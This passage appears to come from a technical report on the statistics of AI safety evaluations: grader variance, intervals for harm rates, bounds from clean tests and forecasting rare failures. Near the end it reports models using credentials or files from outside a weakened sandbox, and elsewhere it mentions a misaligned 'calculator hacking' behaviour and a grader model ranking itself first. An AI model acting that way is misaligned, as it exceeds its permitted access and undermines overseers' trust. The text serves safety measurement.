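Messing applied this method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. MLCommons funded his salary for the work, and he contracts for the organisation. He has also accepted a position at Google DeepMind.

He sampled 36 prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories, and collected one response to each prompt from each of four models. After dropping three refusals, he had the 141 responses mentioned earlier. Three model graders labeled each response eight times under every combination of five wordings and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 labels and cost about $12.

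Messing attributed 44% of the variance in single labels to the interaction between response and grader. A later version of his analysis divides up the variance of the overall rate, which is what an error bar describes. There the panel of graders accounts for 43.8%, differences between prompts within a hazard category for 20.8%, the interaction between response and grader for 16.7%, and the interaction between wording and grader for 12.4%. The match between 44% and 43.8% is a coincidence. Averaging over responses lowers the share from disagreements about individual responses and raises the share from graders' general strictness.

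Messing then projected the standard error of 360 possible designs. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each, on the same 141 responses, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, from about 3 cents to 30 cents at the prices he paid. Using all five wordings, three graders and eight repeats would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

These projections come from a small pilot. Three prompts per category can't represent a category well, and with one response per prompt from each model, the analysis can't separate the effect of prompt choice from the randomness of generations. It also omits the interaction between grader and tested model, as Messing acknowledges. Anand objects that an analysis like this treats the response as the thing being measured, and so assesses the quality of labels. It doesn't show how reliably the benchmark separates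 one model from another, which depends on the omitted interaction and the limit it puts on reliability when there is only one grader.

The percentages also depend on the statistical scale. When Messing refitted the single-label analysis on a logarithmic scale suited to yes-or-no data, the share for response and grader rose from 44% to 87%. The order of importance stayed the same, but he warns that the projected gains don't apply to tests with a different harmful-response rate. His pilot is therefore more useful to other evaluators as a template for their own pilots than as a source of numbers.

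### Why wording mattered little there and a lot on HarmBench

Messing concluded that the wording of the grader's instructions contributed negligible variance by itself. But Zhang shifted DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate on HarmBench by up to 24 points by changing only the instructions.

The two results conflict less when they are put on the same scale. DeepSeek V3's rates under Zhang's 12 versions had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points around an average of 26%. That variation equals 0.088²/(0.26 × 0.74), or 4%, of the variance in single labels. In Messing's single-label analysis, wording also accounted for about 4% of the variance. A source with such a small share of the variance in single labels can still cause most of the error in a rate, because it moves hundreds of labels in the same direction.

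The designs also treat interactions between wording and grader differently. Zhang's main experiment used one grader, so any quirk in how that grader responds to a phrase counts as an effect of wording. Messing used three graders and could separate a wording's effect on all of them from its effect on one. The grader-specific effect is the 12.4% in his later analysis. An evaluator who uses a single grader can't separate the two effects and should plan for something closer to Zhang's result.

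The researchers also differed in which wordings they included, which matters because much of Zhang's shift came from one unusually strict phrasing. Messing calls his estimate for wording a lower bound. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data.

Finally, wording can change only the labels of borderline responses. Messing's graders labeled 94% of the responses safe and were unanimous about most of them. Zhang's grader had more borderline cases to label in HarmBench, especially among the copyright requests.

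### Coverage on Chatbot Arena and the gain from picking the best run

Messing shows most clearly with Chatbot Arena data that more data can make a confidence interval less reliable. He had three graders judge 4,676 matches, each between two models' answers, under five wordings. He then drew samples of different sizes and checked how often a 95% interval from one grader and one wording contained the average over all 15 combinations. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000. Intervals that included the variance from graders and wordings contained the average at least 95% of the time.

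That test's target was the graders' own average, so it shows whether an interval allows for other graders and wordings, not whether the graders are right. The human votes give a separate check on whether they are right. When the graders scored each answer from 1 to 5, averaging over graders and wordings raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they compared the two answers directly, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

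Variance that an error bar omits also gives developers something to exploit. If a developer tries K configurations of equal quality and reports the best one, the expected gain is

expected gain = E[max of K standard normal draws] × standard deviation between configurations

The first factor is about 1.5 for 10 tries and 2.0 for 27. In the company's example, graders and wordings together have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points. Reporting the lowest rate from 10 random pairs of grader and wording would lower the result from 20% to about 14.5%, and using 27 pairs would lower it to about 13%, with no change to the model.

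The number 27 comes from Meta's testing of Llama 4. Singh and colleagues documented in 2025 that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the top score. The variants were different models, so some of the best one's lead may have been real. Messing calculated how much chance alone could add to the top score if all 27 variants were equally good and each had 3,464 votes, the median at launch. Under human voting, chance would add about 10 points on the Arena's rating scale. If one grader with one wording replaced the voters, it would add 41 points, enough to make a model appear to win 56% of its matches against an equal. Averaging over three graders and five wordings would reduce the gain to 7 points.

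### Regression models that estimate everything together

The subtraction method works best when the evaluators have tried every combination equally often. With missing labels or uneven numbers of prompts, a regression model is more practical. A *mixed* model contains both fixed effects, such as the difference between two tested models, and random effects, such as the differences between prompts. For yes-or-no labels, it usually predicts the log-odds of a harmful response:

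ln(p/(1 − p)) = average + model + prompt + grader + wording + interactions

The log-odds scale keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%. It also makes the size of an effect in percentage points depend on the starting rate. A grader whose strictness adds 0.2 to the log-odds raises a rate of 20% to 23.4%, but a rate of 1% to only 1.2%.

Keller and colleagues used statistical models of this kind. Besides narrowing the intervals, the regression divides the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency within a question. In an example from NIST, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On problems about logical validity, they were less consistent on the same question. Two categories of harm with equal rates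 could differ in the same way. The company would then improve its estimate more by adding new prompts in the first category and by generating more responses to each prompt in the second.

The UK AI Security Institute has built a Bayesian version, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe in *HiBayES*. It arranges results in levels, such as repeats within prompts and prompts within subject areas. The estimate for each group then borrows information from the others, a process called partial pooling. In a simplified form, the weight on a group's own result is

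weight = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance of the group's rate)

Suppose the company's overall rate is 20%, the rates for categories of harm have a standard deviation of 8 points, and one category has 8 harmful responses out of 20, an observed rate of 40%. With so few prompts, that rate gets a weight of only 0.44, and the pooled estimate is about 29%. With 80 harmful responses out of 200, the weight would be 0.89 and the estimate about 38%.

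Pooling makes estimates from small samples more stable, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for costly agent tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. But if an AI model is unusually dangerous in one rarely tested category, pooling pulls the estimate for that category towards the others and understates the danger. Evaluators should therefore publish the unpooled counts as well.

Under one of the paper's rules, two models count as equivalent if the 95% interval of one lies entirely inside the interval of the other. This rule needs particular care. Suppose model A responds harmfully to 100 of 500 prompts and model B to 4 of 20. Model B's interval runs from about 8% to 42% and contains all of model A's, so the models would count as equivalent even though model B could be twice as harmful.

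*Skewed Score* by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), from the same institute, gives a better rule. The evaluator sets in advance a range of differences too small to matter, and declares equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference falls within that range. Their example range is ±0.18 on the log-odds scale, or about 3 percentage points either side of a 20% rate.

Dubois and colleagues extend the framework to graders. Their regression can estimate the differences between the tested models while accounting for each grader's strictness, a grader's preference for one model's responses, disagreements about particular items and a preference for longer answers. It can also group individual graders into people and language models and estimate the difference between the groups. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, so it shows which effects the method can detect but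 not how large they are in real tests.

### The dispute over fixed and random graders

An evaluator who fits such a model has to decide whether graders are a fixed or a random source. Messing calls them fixed. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, do the same, on the ground that each grader's leniency is a persistent property. They define the true score as the average over a chosen pool of graders. If the pool has N graders and the evaluator uses G of them, the graders' contribution to the variance is

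V(grader)/G × (N − G)/(N − 1)

The last factor corrects for sampling graders from a small pool. It is zero when the evaluator uses every grader in the pool, because no graders are then chosen at random.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, with three tested models and five graders. When they scored a model with a single grader picked from the five, the choice of grader accounted for more than 94% of the variance in its score. One grader, Qwen 2.5 7B, ranked itself first, although the other graders' consensus ranked it last. Their remedy is to rotate the graders so that each scores an equal share of the responses. With five labels per conversation, rotation produced 30% to 35% less variance than picking a grader at random for each response, at the same cost.

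Rotation eliminates each grader's departure from the pool's average. It doesn't eliminate any leniency that all five graders share, so Zhu and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it eliminates bias.

Anand instead treats the graders in a study as draws from a wider set that an evaluator might reasonably have used. The estimate then depends on which graders belong to that set, as Anand's single-grader ceilings did. Those who reject treating graders as random can fairly object that nobody has defined the set. But a reader who hears that a model "responds harmfully 20% of the time" will expect another competent grader to find about the same rate, and a fixed-grader interval doesn't account for how much that grader's result might differ.

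Whether to treat a source as fixed or as a sample should depend on the claim, as Kishore argues. In the artificial data, ratings averaged over three models and four wordings had a reliability of 0.93 if the claim extended to other models, and 0.98 if it concerned only those three. Messing's Chatbot Arena interval allows for new graders, and he notes that an interval for the existing panel would hold the graders fixed.

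Treating the company's four graders as fixed would narrow the interval from ±5.0 to ±4.6. With a single grader, it would narrow the interval more, from ±7.9 to ±6.8. The company could also treat its graders as a sample from a limited pool. If it can list 12 acceptable graders and picks four at random, the correction factor is 8/11, so the graders contribute about 27% less variance than they would if the supply were unlimited.

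Neither treatment deals with errors that all the graders share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 language models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with trained experts' ratings. The choice of model and instructions reliably explained only 15% of the error in predicting how much pupils learned, and combining the models made the predictions worse. A G-study of those graders could therefore give a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

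### Estimating a component from three or four levels

Treating graders as random requires an estimate of how much they vary, and most studies have only three or four. If graders' rates follow a bell curve and the study estimates their standard deviation at 2 points, the 95% interval for the true value is as follows:

| Graders in the study | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
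| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 points |
| 4 | 1.1 to 7.5 points |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 points |
| 20 | 1.5 to 2.9 points |

Kishore's artificial data show the same problem. The estimated variance component for differences in strictness between three models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Messing's 43.8% share also comes from three graders. If those graders are treated as a sample of graders in general, and every other component is assumed to be exactly right, the same calculation gives an interval of about 17% to 97% for that share.

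A small study can also estimate the variance between graders as zero when it isn't. In the earlier example with 100 responses, chance disagreements contributed 4 squared points. If the three graders had found 19%, 20% and 21%, the variance of their rates would have been 1, and subtracting 4 would have left −3, which software reports as zero. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* warns that this can happen with fewer than five groups. If the true standard deviation between graders were 2 points, a study with three graders and 100 responses would estimate zero 39% of the time. With 1,000 responses, it would still do so about 9% of the time. An estimate of zero from three graders is therefore poor evidence that the choice of grader doesn't matter.

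Researchers disagree about how many levels are enough. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study from ecology, lists customary minimums of five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and says these thresholds seem arbitrary. The usual advice is to treat a source with four or fewer levels as fixed. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simulations that having few levels did little harm to estimates of the fixed effects, even though the variance between levels was hard to estimate. By the same logic, three graders may be enough to compare models A and B as scored by those graders, but they provide little information about how a fourth would differ.

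Bayesian models can estimate a source's variance from very few levels, such as three graders, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior, the range of values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which the standard deviation between subject areas is almost certainly below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. If an evaluator used the same prior for graders, it would make a standard deviation above about 3 percentage points very unlikely at a 20% rate, and data from three graders could hardly change that. An evaluator with few graders should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results.

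More wordings are easy to add, and Kishore suggests six to ten. Good graders are harder to find, but a company can reuse estimates from earlier tests with similar responses and the same rubric. It can also widen its interval to allow for the uncertainty in the variance components. With four graders and four wordings, a standard approximation raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.08 and widens the interval from ±5.0 to ±5.3. If the company used that study only as a pilot and then ran the real test with one grader and one wording, the multiplier would be 2.30 and the interval would grow from ±7.9 to ±9.3.

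## Claims that a harm is rare or absent

The company's model gave 100 harmful responses to 500 prompts, but some tests find none. In that case, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so a developer might wrongly announce that the harm doesn't occur.

### The upper bound from zero failures

Suppose a model responds harmfully at a true rate p, and a test consists of n independent trials. The probability that every response is harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

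upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n independent trials produces a harmful response, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful responses is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the bound is 0.58%, so a clean result is compatible with about 5,800 harmful responses in a million similar requests. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one in 100,000 takes 300,000.

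Each source of variance can weaken the bound. If the 520 prompts come from 52 templates of ten, with the within-template correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the effective sample size is about 141 and the bound rises to 2.1%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur warns that using the effective sample size this way is only a first approximation, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing no harmful responses. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own harm rate. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of 1.3%. In a clean test all the labels are the same, so the company can't estimate the correlation from it and would have to use results from earlier models.

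A grader that misses harmful responses also weakens the bound. If it catches 80% of them and flags none, the 0.58% bound applies only to harmful responses it would catch, and the bound on all harmful responses is 0.58/0.80 = 0.72%. The 80% is also uncertain. If it came from catching 16 of 20 known harmful responses, the true catch rate could be as low as 58%, which would raise the bound to 1%.

| Condition | 95% upper bound after 520 clean results |
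|---|---|
| Independent prompts, perfect grader | 0.58% |
| Grader catches 80% of harmful responses | 0.72% |
| 52 templates of ten, correlation 0.3 | 1.3% |
| Deployment population differs in unknown ways | None |

The last row is a reminder of Kaur's earlier point about the gap between test prompts and real use.

In the worst case, a clean result comes from a check that couldn't have detected the problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which would put the failure rate below 3% by the rule of three. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The model grader had often noted such problems, but the gate didn't receive its notes and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Correcting for grader error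 doesn't help here, because the gate produced no flags to scale up.

Evaluators also need to say what they counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The evaluators had sampled five responses per prompt, but the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

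### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind about two possible harm rates, one of them half the other. The answer is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

The odds someone should give the higher rate after seeing the result are their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence for either rate.

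| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean results | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% | Clean results needed to rule out the higher rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 299 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 29,956 |

At a 1% rate, 299 prompts meet the conventional 95% standard, because a model that bad would pass all of them less than 5% of the time. AdvBench is easily large enough for that. At 0.1%, its 520 prompts barely discriminate between the rate and half of it. (The last column answers a different question from the other two. A model with a 0.5% rate would still pass 299 prompts 22% of the time, so passing them rules out 1% much more firmly than it separates 1% from 0.5%.)

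For rare harms, the number of clean trials needed to multiply the odds by a factor τ is approximately

n = −ln(τ) / (higher rate × (1 − lower rate / higher rate))

Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the largest feasible test and requires only that a result with no failures halve the odds that the harm is present. If the harm occurs in fewer than about 1.4 in 100,000 trials, a test of that size can't meet this requirement, even with no failures.

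This limit depends on the required change in the odds and the number of trials. Requiring a tenfold change raises it to 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur suggests basing the requirement on how bad each kind of error would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a clean result has to cut the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts at a 1% rate and about 92,000 at 0.01%. Tests can also exceed 100,000 trials. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4's real use, and a clean test of that size would lower Kaur's limit to about 2 in a million.

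Their audit provides a good example of an absence claim with its assumptions stated. They looked for new types of misaligned behaviour, found none, and concluded that no such type occurred at a rate of 2.86 in 100,000 or higher. The rule of three would have given a bound of 0.43 in 100,000. Theirs is nearly seven times higher because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new types. There is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking, the one new type they knew of, but that behaviour was fairly common.

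### What skilled testing adds

Kaur's limit assumes that trials are approximately independent and that the scoring rule is fixed. A stricter rule, which counts more outputs as harmful, can bring a category back above the limit, but the claim then covers a broader kind of harm.

Kaur accepts that one attempt by a skilled attacker is more informative than thousands of prompts from a fixed list, provided that the attack discriminates between safe and unsafe models. Suppose an expert campaign would elicit the harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for unsafe versus acceptable. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05% equally well. A high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a failed attack informative.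 If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio for a failure would be only 0.10/0.15 = 0.67.

These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to get. Measuring the first requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability (a positive control), and measuring the second requires a model known to be acceptable. A series of 100 prompts counts as one trial if an expert bases each prompt on the previous reply.

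If skilled testers fail to elicit a harm from a model, that is evidence that attackers with the same skill can't easily elicit it. Their failure doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter the harm.

### Why randomness between responses matters for the worst case

With hundreds of prompts, the randomness of individual responses has little effect on an average rate, but it can determine whether a harmful response appears at least once. Suppose two models both refuse all 500 test prompts. The first will never comply, while the second has a one-in-10,000 chance of complying each time. Their true compliance rates differ by only 0.01 percentage points, and the second model would refuse all 500 prompts about 95% of the time. Over 10 million such requests, however, it would give about 1,000 harmful responses.

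The probability of at least one harmful response in N independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a deployed model is used 10 million times and the harm occurs at a rate of 3 in 10 million, the probability that it occurs at least once is about 95%. Keeping that probability below 5% requires a rate under about 5 in a billion. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take nearly 600 million test trials without the harm, about 60 times the number of uses in the deployment.

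Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repeated tries. They sent five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They took one response per request at temperature 0, then 10,000 per request at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
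|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but with more after about 1,000 tries each.

Grader errors could inflate the last column. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 responses for 63% of requests that never draw a harmful response. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this grader wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's responses. Unless it wrongly flagged far more of the Llama models' responses, most of the increase for those models is real.

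Sampling 10,000 responses per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from this altered version, and weighted each harmful response by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

A response that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original does counts as one thousandth of a response. The results matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have for commercial models. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by periodically shifting the sampling budget towards partly written responses that look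 likely to end in harm.

Wording affects estimates of rare harms much more than it affects averages. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, and some raised the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for a single phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the risk from everyone who might make the request.

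### Forecasting the worst prompt in a deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method, developed mostly at Anthropic, has four steps.

The first step is to estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. A prompt with a 1% chance and a prompt with a one-in-a-billion chance will both usually look safe after one try, but the first is ten million times more likely to produce the behaviour.

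Second, convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the tiny values and increases with p.

Third, take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it:

ln(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this scale.

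The fourth step is to extend the line to a share of 1/n, because the worst of n prompts should have roughly the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Solving for the score at that share and converting it back to a probability gives the estimate for the worst prompt.

Suppose 1,000 test prompts give a score of −2.0 at the one-in-100 level and −1.5 at the one-in-1,000 level (invented figures). Each tenfold increase in prompts then adds 0.5 to the highest score:

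| Number of prompts | Highest score | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 37% |

No prompt in the test had much more than a 1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, but the method forecasts that one of the next 100,000 prompts will have about a 20% chance.

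The same line can also be used to forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful response when each deployment prompt is tried once. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A model without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to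 all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method they tested. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would output one specific sentence containing the answer. This can be calculated without sampling, but a model can reveal the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and searched them for a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

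All of this assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model's replies. The deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Forecasting for billions of requests from a test of 1,000 would require extending the line at least twice as far on a logarithmic scale.

### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times larger than the test set.

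The forecast error can be divided into three parts. The first is noise from having only a few top scores, which tends to make forecasts too high and may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is curvature, because a line fitted to the tail of the scores overshoots or undershoots if the tail isn't straight on the chosen scale. The third arises when the test happens to miss a rare, risky kind of prompt. Suppose one user in 10,000 writes in a code that the model has never learned to refuse. A test of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real traffic would have a 90% chance of including no coded prompts, and the forecast would then reflect only the other users. A deployment of a million prompts would include about 100 coded ones.

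No forecasting formula can fix the third problem if common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures fall on the line. In an artificial game where users try to extract a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

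Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful response, rather than of one fixed sentence, and their forecasts for unseen paraphrases were accurate. The test was fairly easy because they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random between an evaluation set and a deployment set, so nearly every request had versions in both. The deployment set was also only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set.

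Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare probabilities without extrapolating. They generate prompts from a known random process, keep the tenth or so that produce the most extreme responses, search for similar prompts that produce responses at least as extreme, and repeat. Three rounds that each keep one tenth reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. The method needs only a model's responses. They tested it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but for excessively long output, not harmful advice. The estimates varied substantially with the process that generated the prompts, so the researchers say the figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

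### When most flagged cases are false

After release, a developer can look for rare harms directly by running a grader over real traffic. Nearly all the flags will then be false, up from three quarters in the earlier example with a 1% harm rate. If 100 of 10 million responses are harmful, a grader that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will flag 80 harmful responses and about 10,000 harmless ones.

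Pinterest uses language models to label posts and estimate how many break its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) shows why false positives matter more than missed violations for this estimate. When 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives. An evaluator who reports that a test found no harm has to worry about missed harms instead, because a result with no flags contains no false positives.

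When a harm is rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if its standard accuracy figures look good. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one detector that gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen non-attack 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, the detector raised 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 model graders at the education company MagicSchool, reports that once real failures had become rare, even a 1% false-positive rate overwhelmed the staff who reviewed the flags.

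People can check the responses that a grader flags as harmful, but this doesn't show how many harmful responses it missed. If they also read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of missed harm is still about 0.1% by the rule of three, or about 10,000 cases in 10 million unflagged responses.

Dobi and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling unevenly. An existing safety model gives each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores or more views are more likely to enter the sample. They then weight each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the estimate still describes everything users saw. A company could sample its model's responses in the same way. The sample would contain many more harmful responses of the kinds that receive high risk scores, but a new kind of harm with a low score would be less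 likely to appear than in a simple random sample.

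## Which sources each kind of safety claim must cover

Few claims depend on every source of variance. If a model has written working malware once, the claim that it can do so doesn't need an error bar for the choice of prompts. The claim that it will never write working malware depends on almost every source of variance.

The table shows what each of seven common claims requires. "Include" means the error estimate must cover the source. "State" means evaluators may hold the source fixed if they say so, and a dash means the source is irrelevant. "Real use" is the gap between the test and deployment, and "People" are the participants in a study of what people can do with a model's help.

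| Claim | Prompts | Generations | Grader | Rubric | Real use | Training run | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets this score on this test | State | Include | State | State | – | – | – |
| Model A is safer than model B | Include | Include | Include | State | State | – | – |
| Harm in use is below a threshold | Include | Include | Include | State | Include | – | – |
| The model can do a given thing | – | – | Include | State | State | – | – |
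| The model cannot do it | Include | Include | Include | State | State | – | – |
| This training method improves safety | Include | Include | Include | State | State | Include | – |
| This model helps novices cause harm | – | – | State | State | State | – | Include |

The marks apply to claims as people usually word them. An evaluator can change many "include" marks to "state" by narrowing the claim, for example from "safer" to "safer according to this grader". The rubric is marked "state" in every row because a claim about harm has no definite meaning until someone defines harm. The mark covers the rubric's definition and threshold, but if several wordings of the definition would work equally well, the error estimate should include the effect of the wording along with the grader's.

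### A score on a fixed test

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities a model can find. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a score of 89.6% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled.

The 89.6% has no sampling error as a record of what happened. But most readers will assume that the model would score about the same again, and whether it would depends on how random its responses are. If a second run changed the result for 10% of the vulnerabilities, the standard error would be √(0.05/1,829), or 0.5 points, by the same calculation as for the company's reruns. A claim about finding vulnerabilities in general also has to cover the choice of these 1,829, which raises the standard error to at least 0.7 points, and higher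 if many come from the same few programs.

Anthropic's four-word note that Opus 5.5 ran without safeguards is a good example of a stated condition. Without it, a reader might expect the same score from the public version.

### Three sandbox rates and two comparisons

Anthropic also tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. How much we can infer about the models from these rates depends on the number of independent scenarios. The table gives 95% intervals for two assumed numbers of scenarios.

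| Comparison | Difference | With 1,000 scenarios per model | With 100 scenarios per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 0.2 points | ±1.5 points | ±4.9 points |
| Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 | 35.9 points | ±3.2 points | ±10.1 points |

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance under either assumption, but the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is not evidence that either model is safer. To detect a true difference of 0.2 points 80% of the time, a study would need about 120,000 scenarios per model, or fewer if both models were tested on the same scenarios and their results were correlated.

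The other sources in this row lead to the same conclusion. If the grader missed a tenth of Mythos 5.2's violations and none of Opus 5.5's, their true violation rates would be 3.4% and 3.3%, and their order would reverse. If the grader caught all of Mythos 5's violations, it would have to miss 92% of Mythos 5.2's to account for the gap between those two models.

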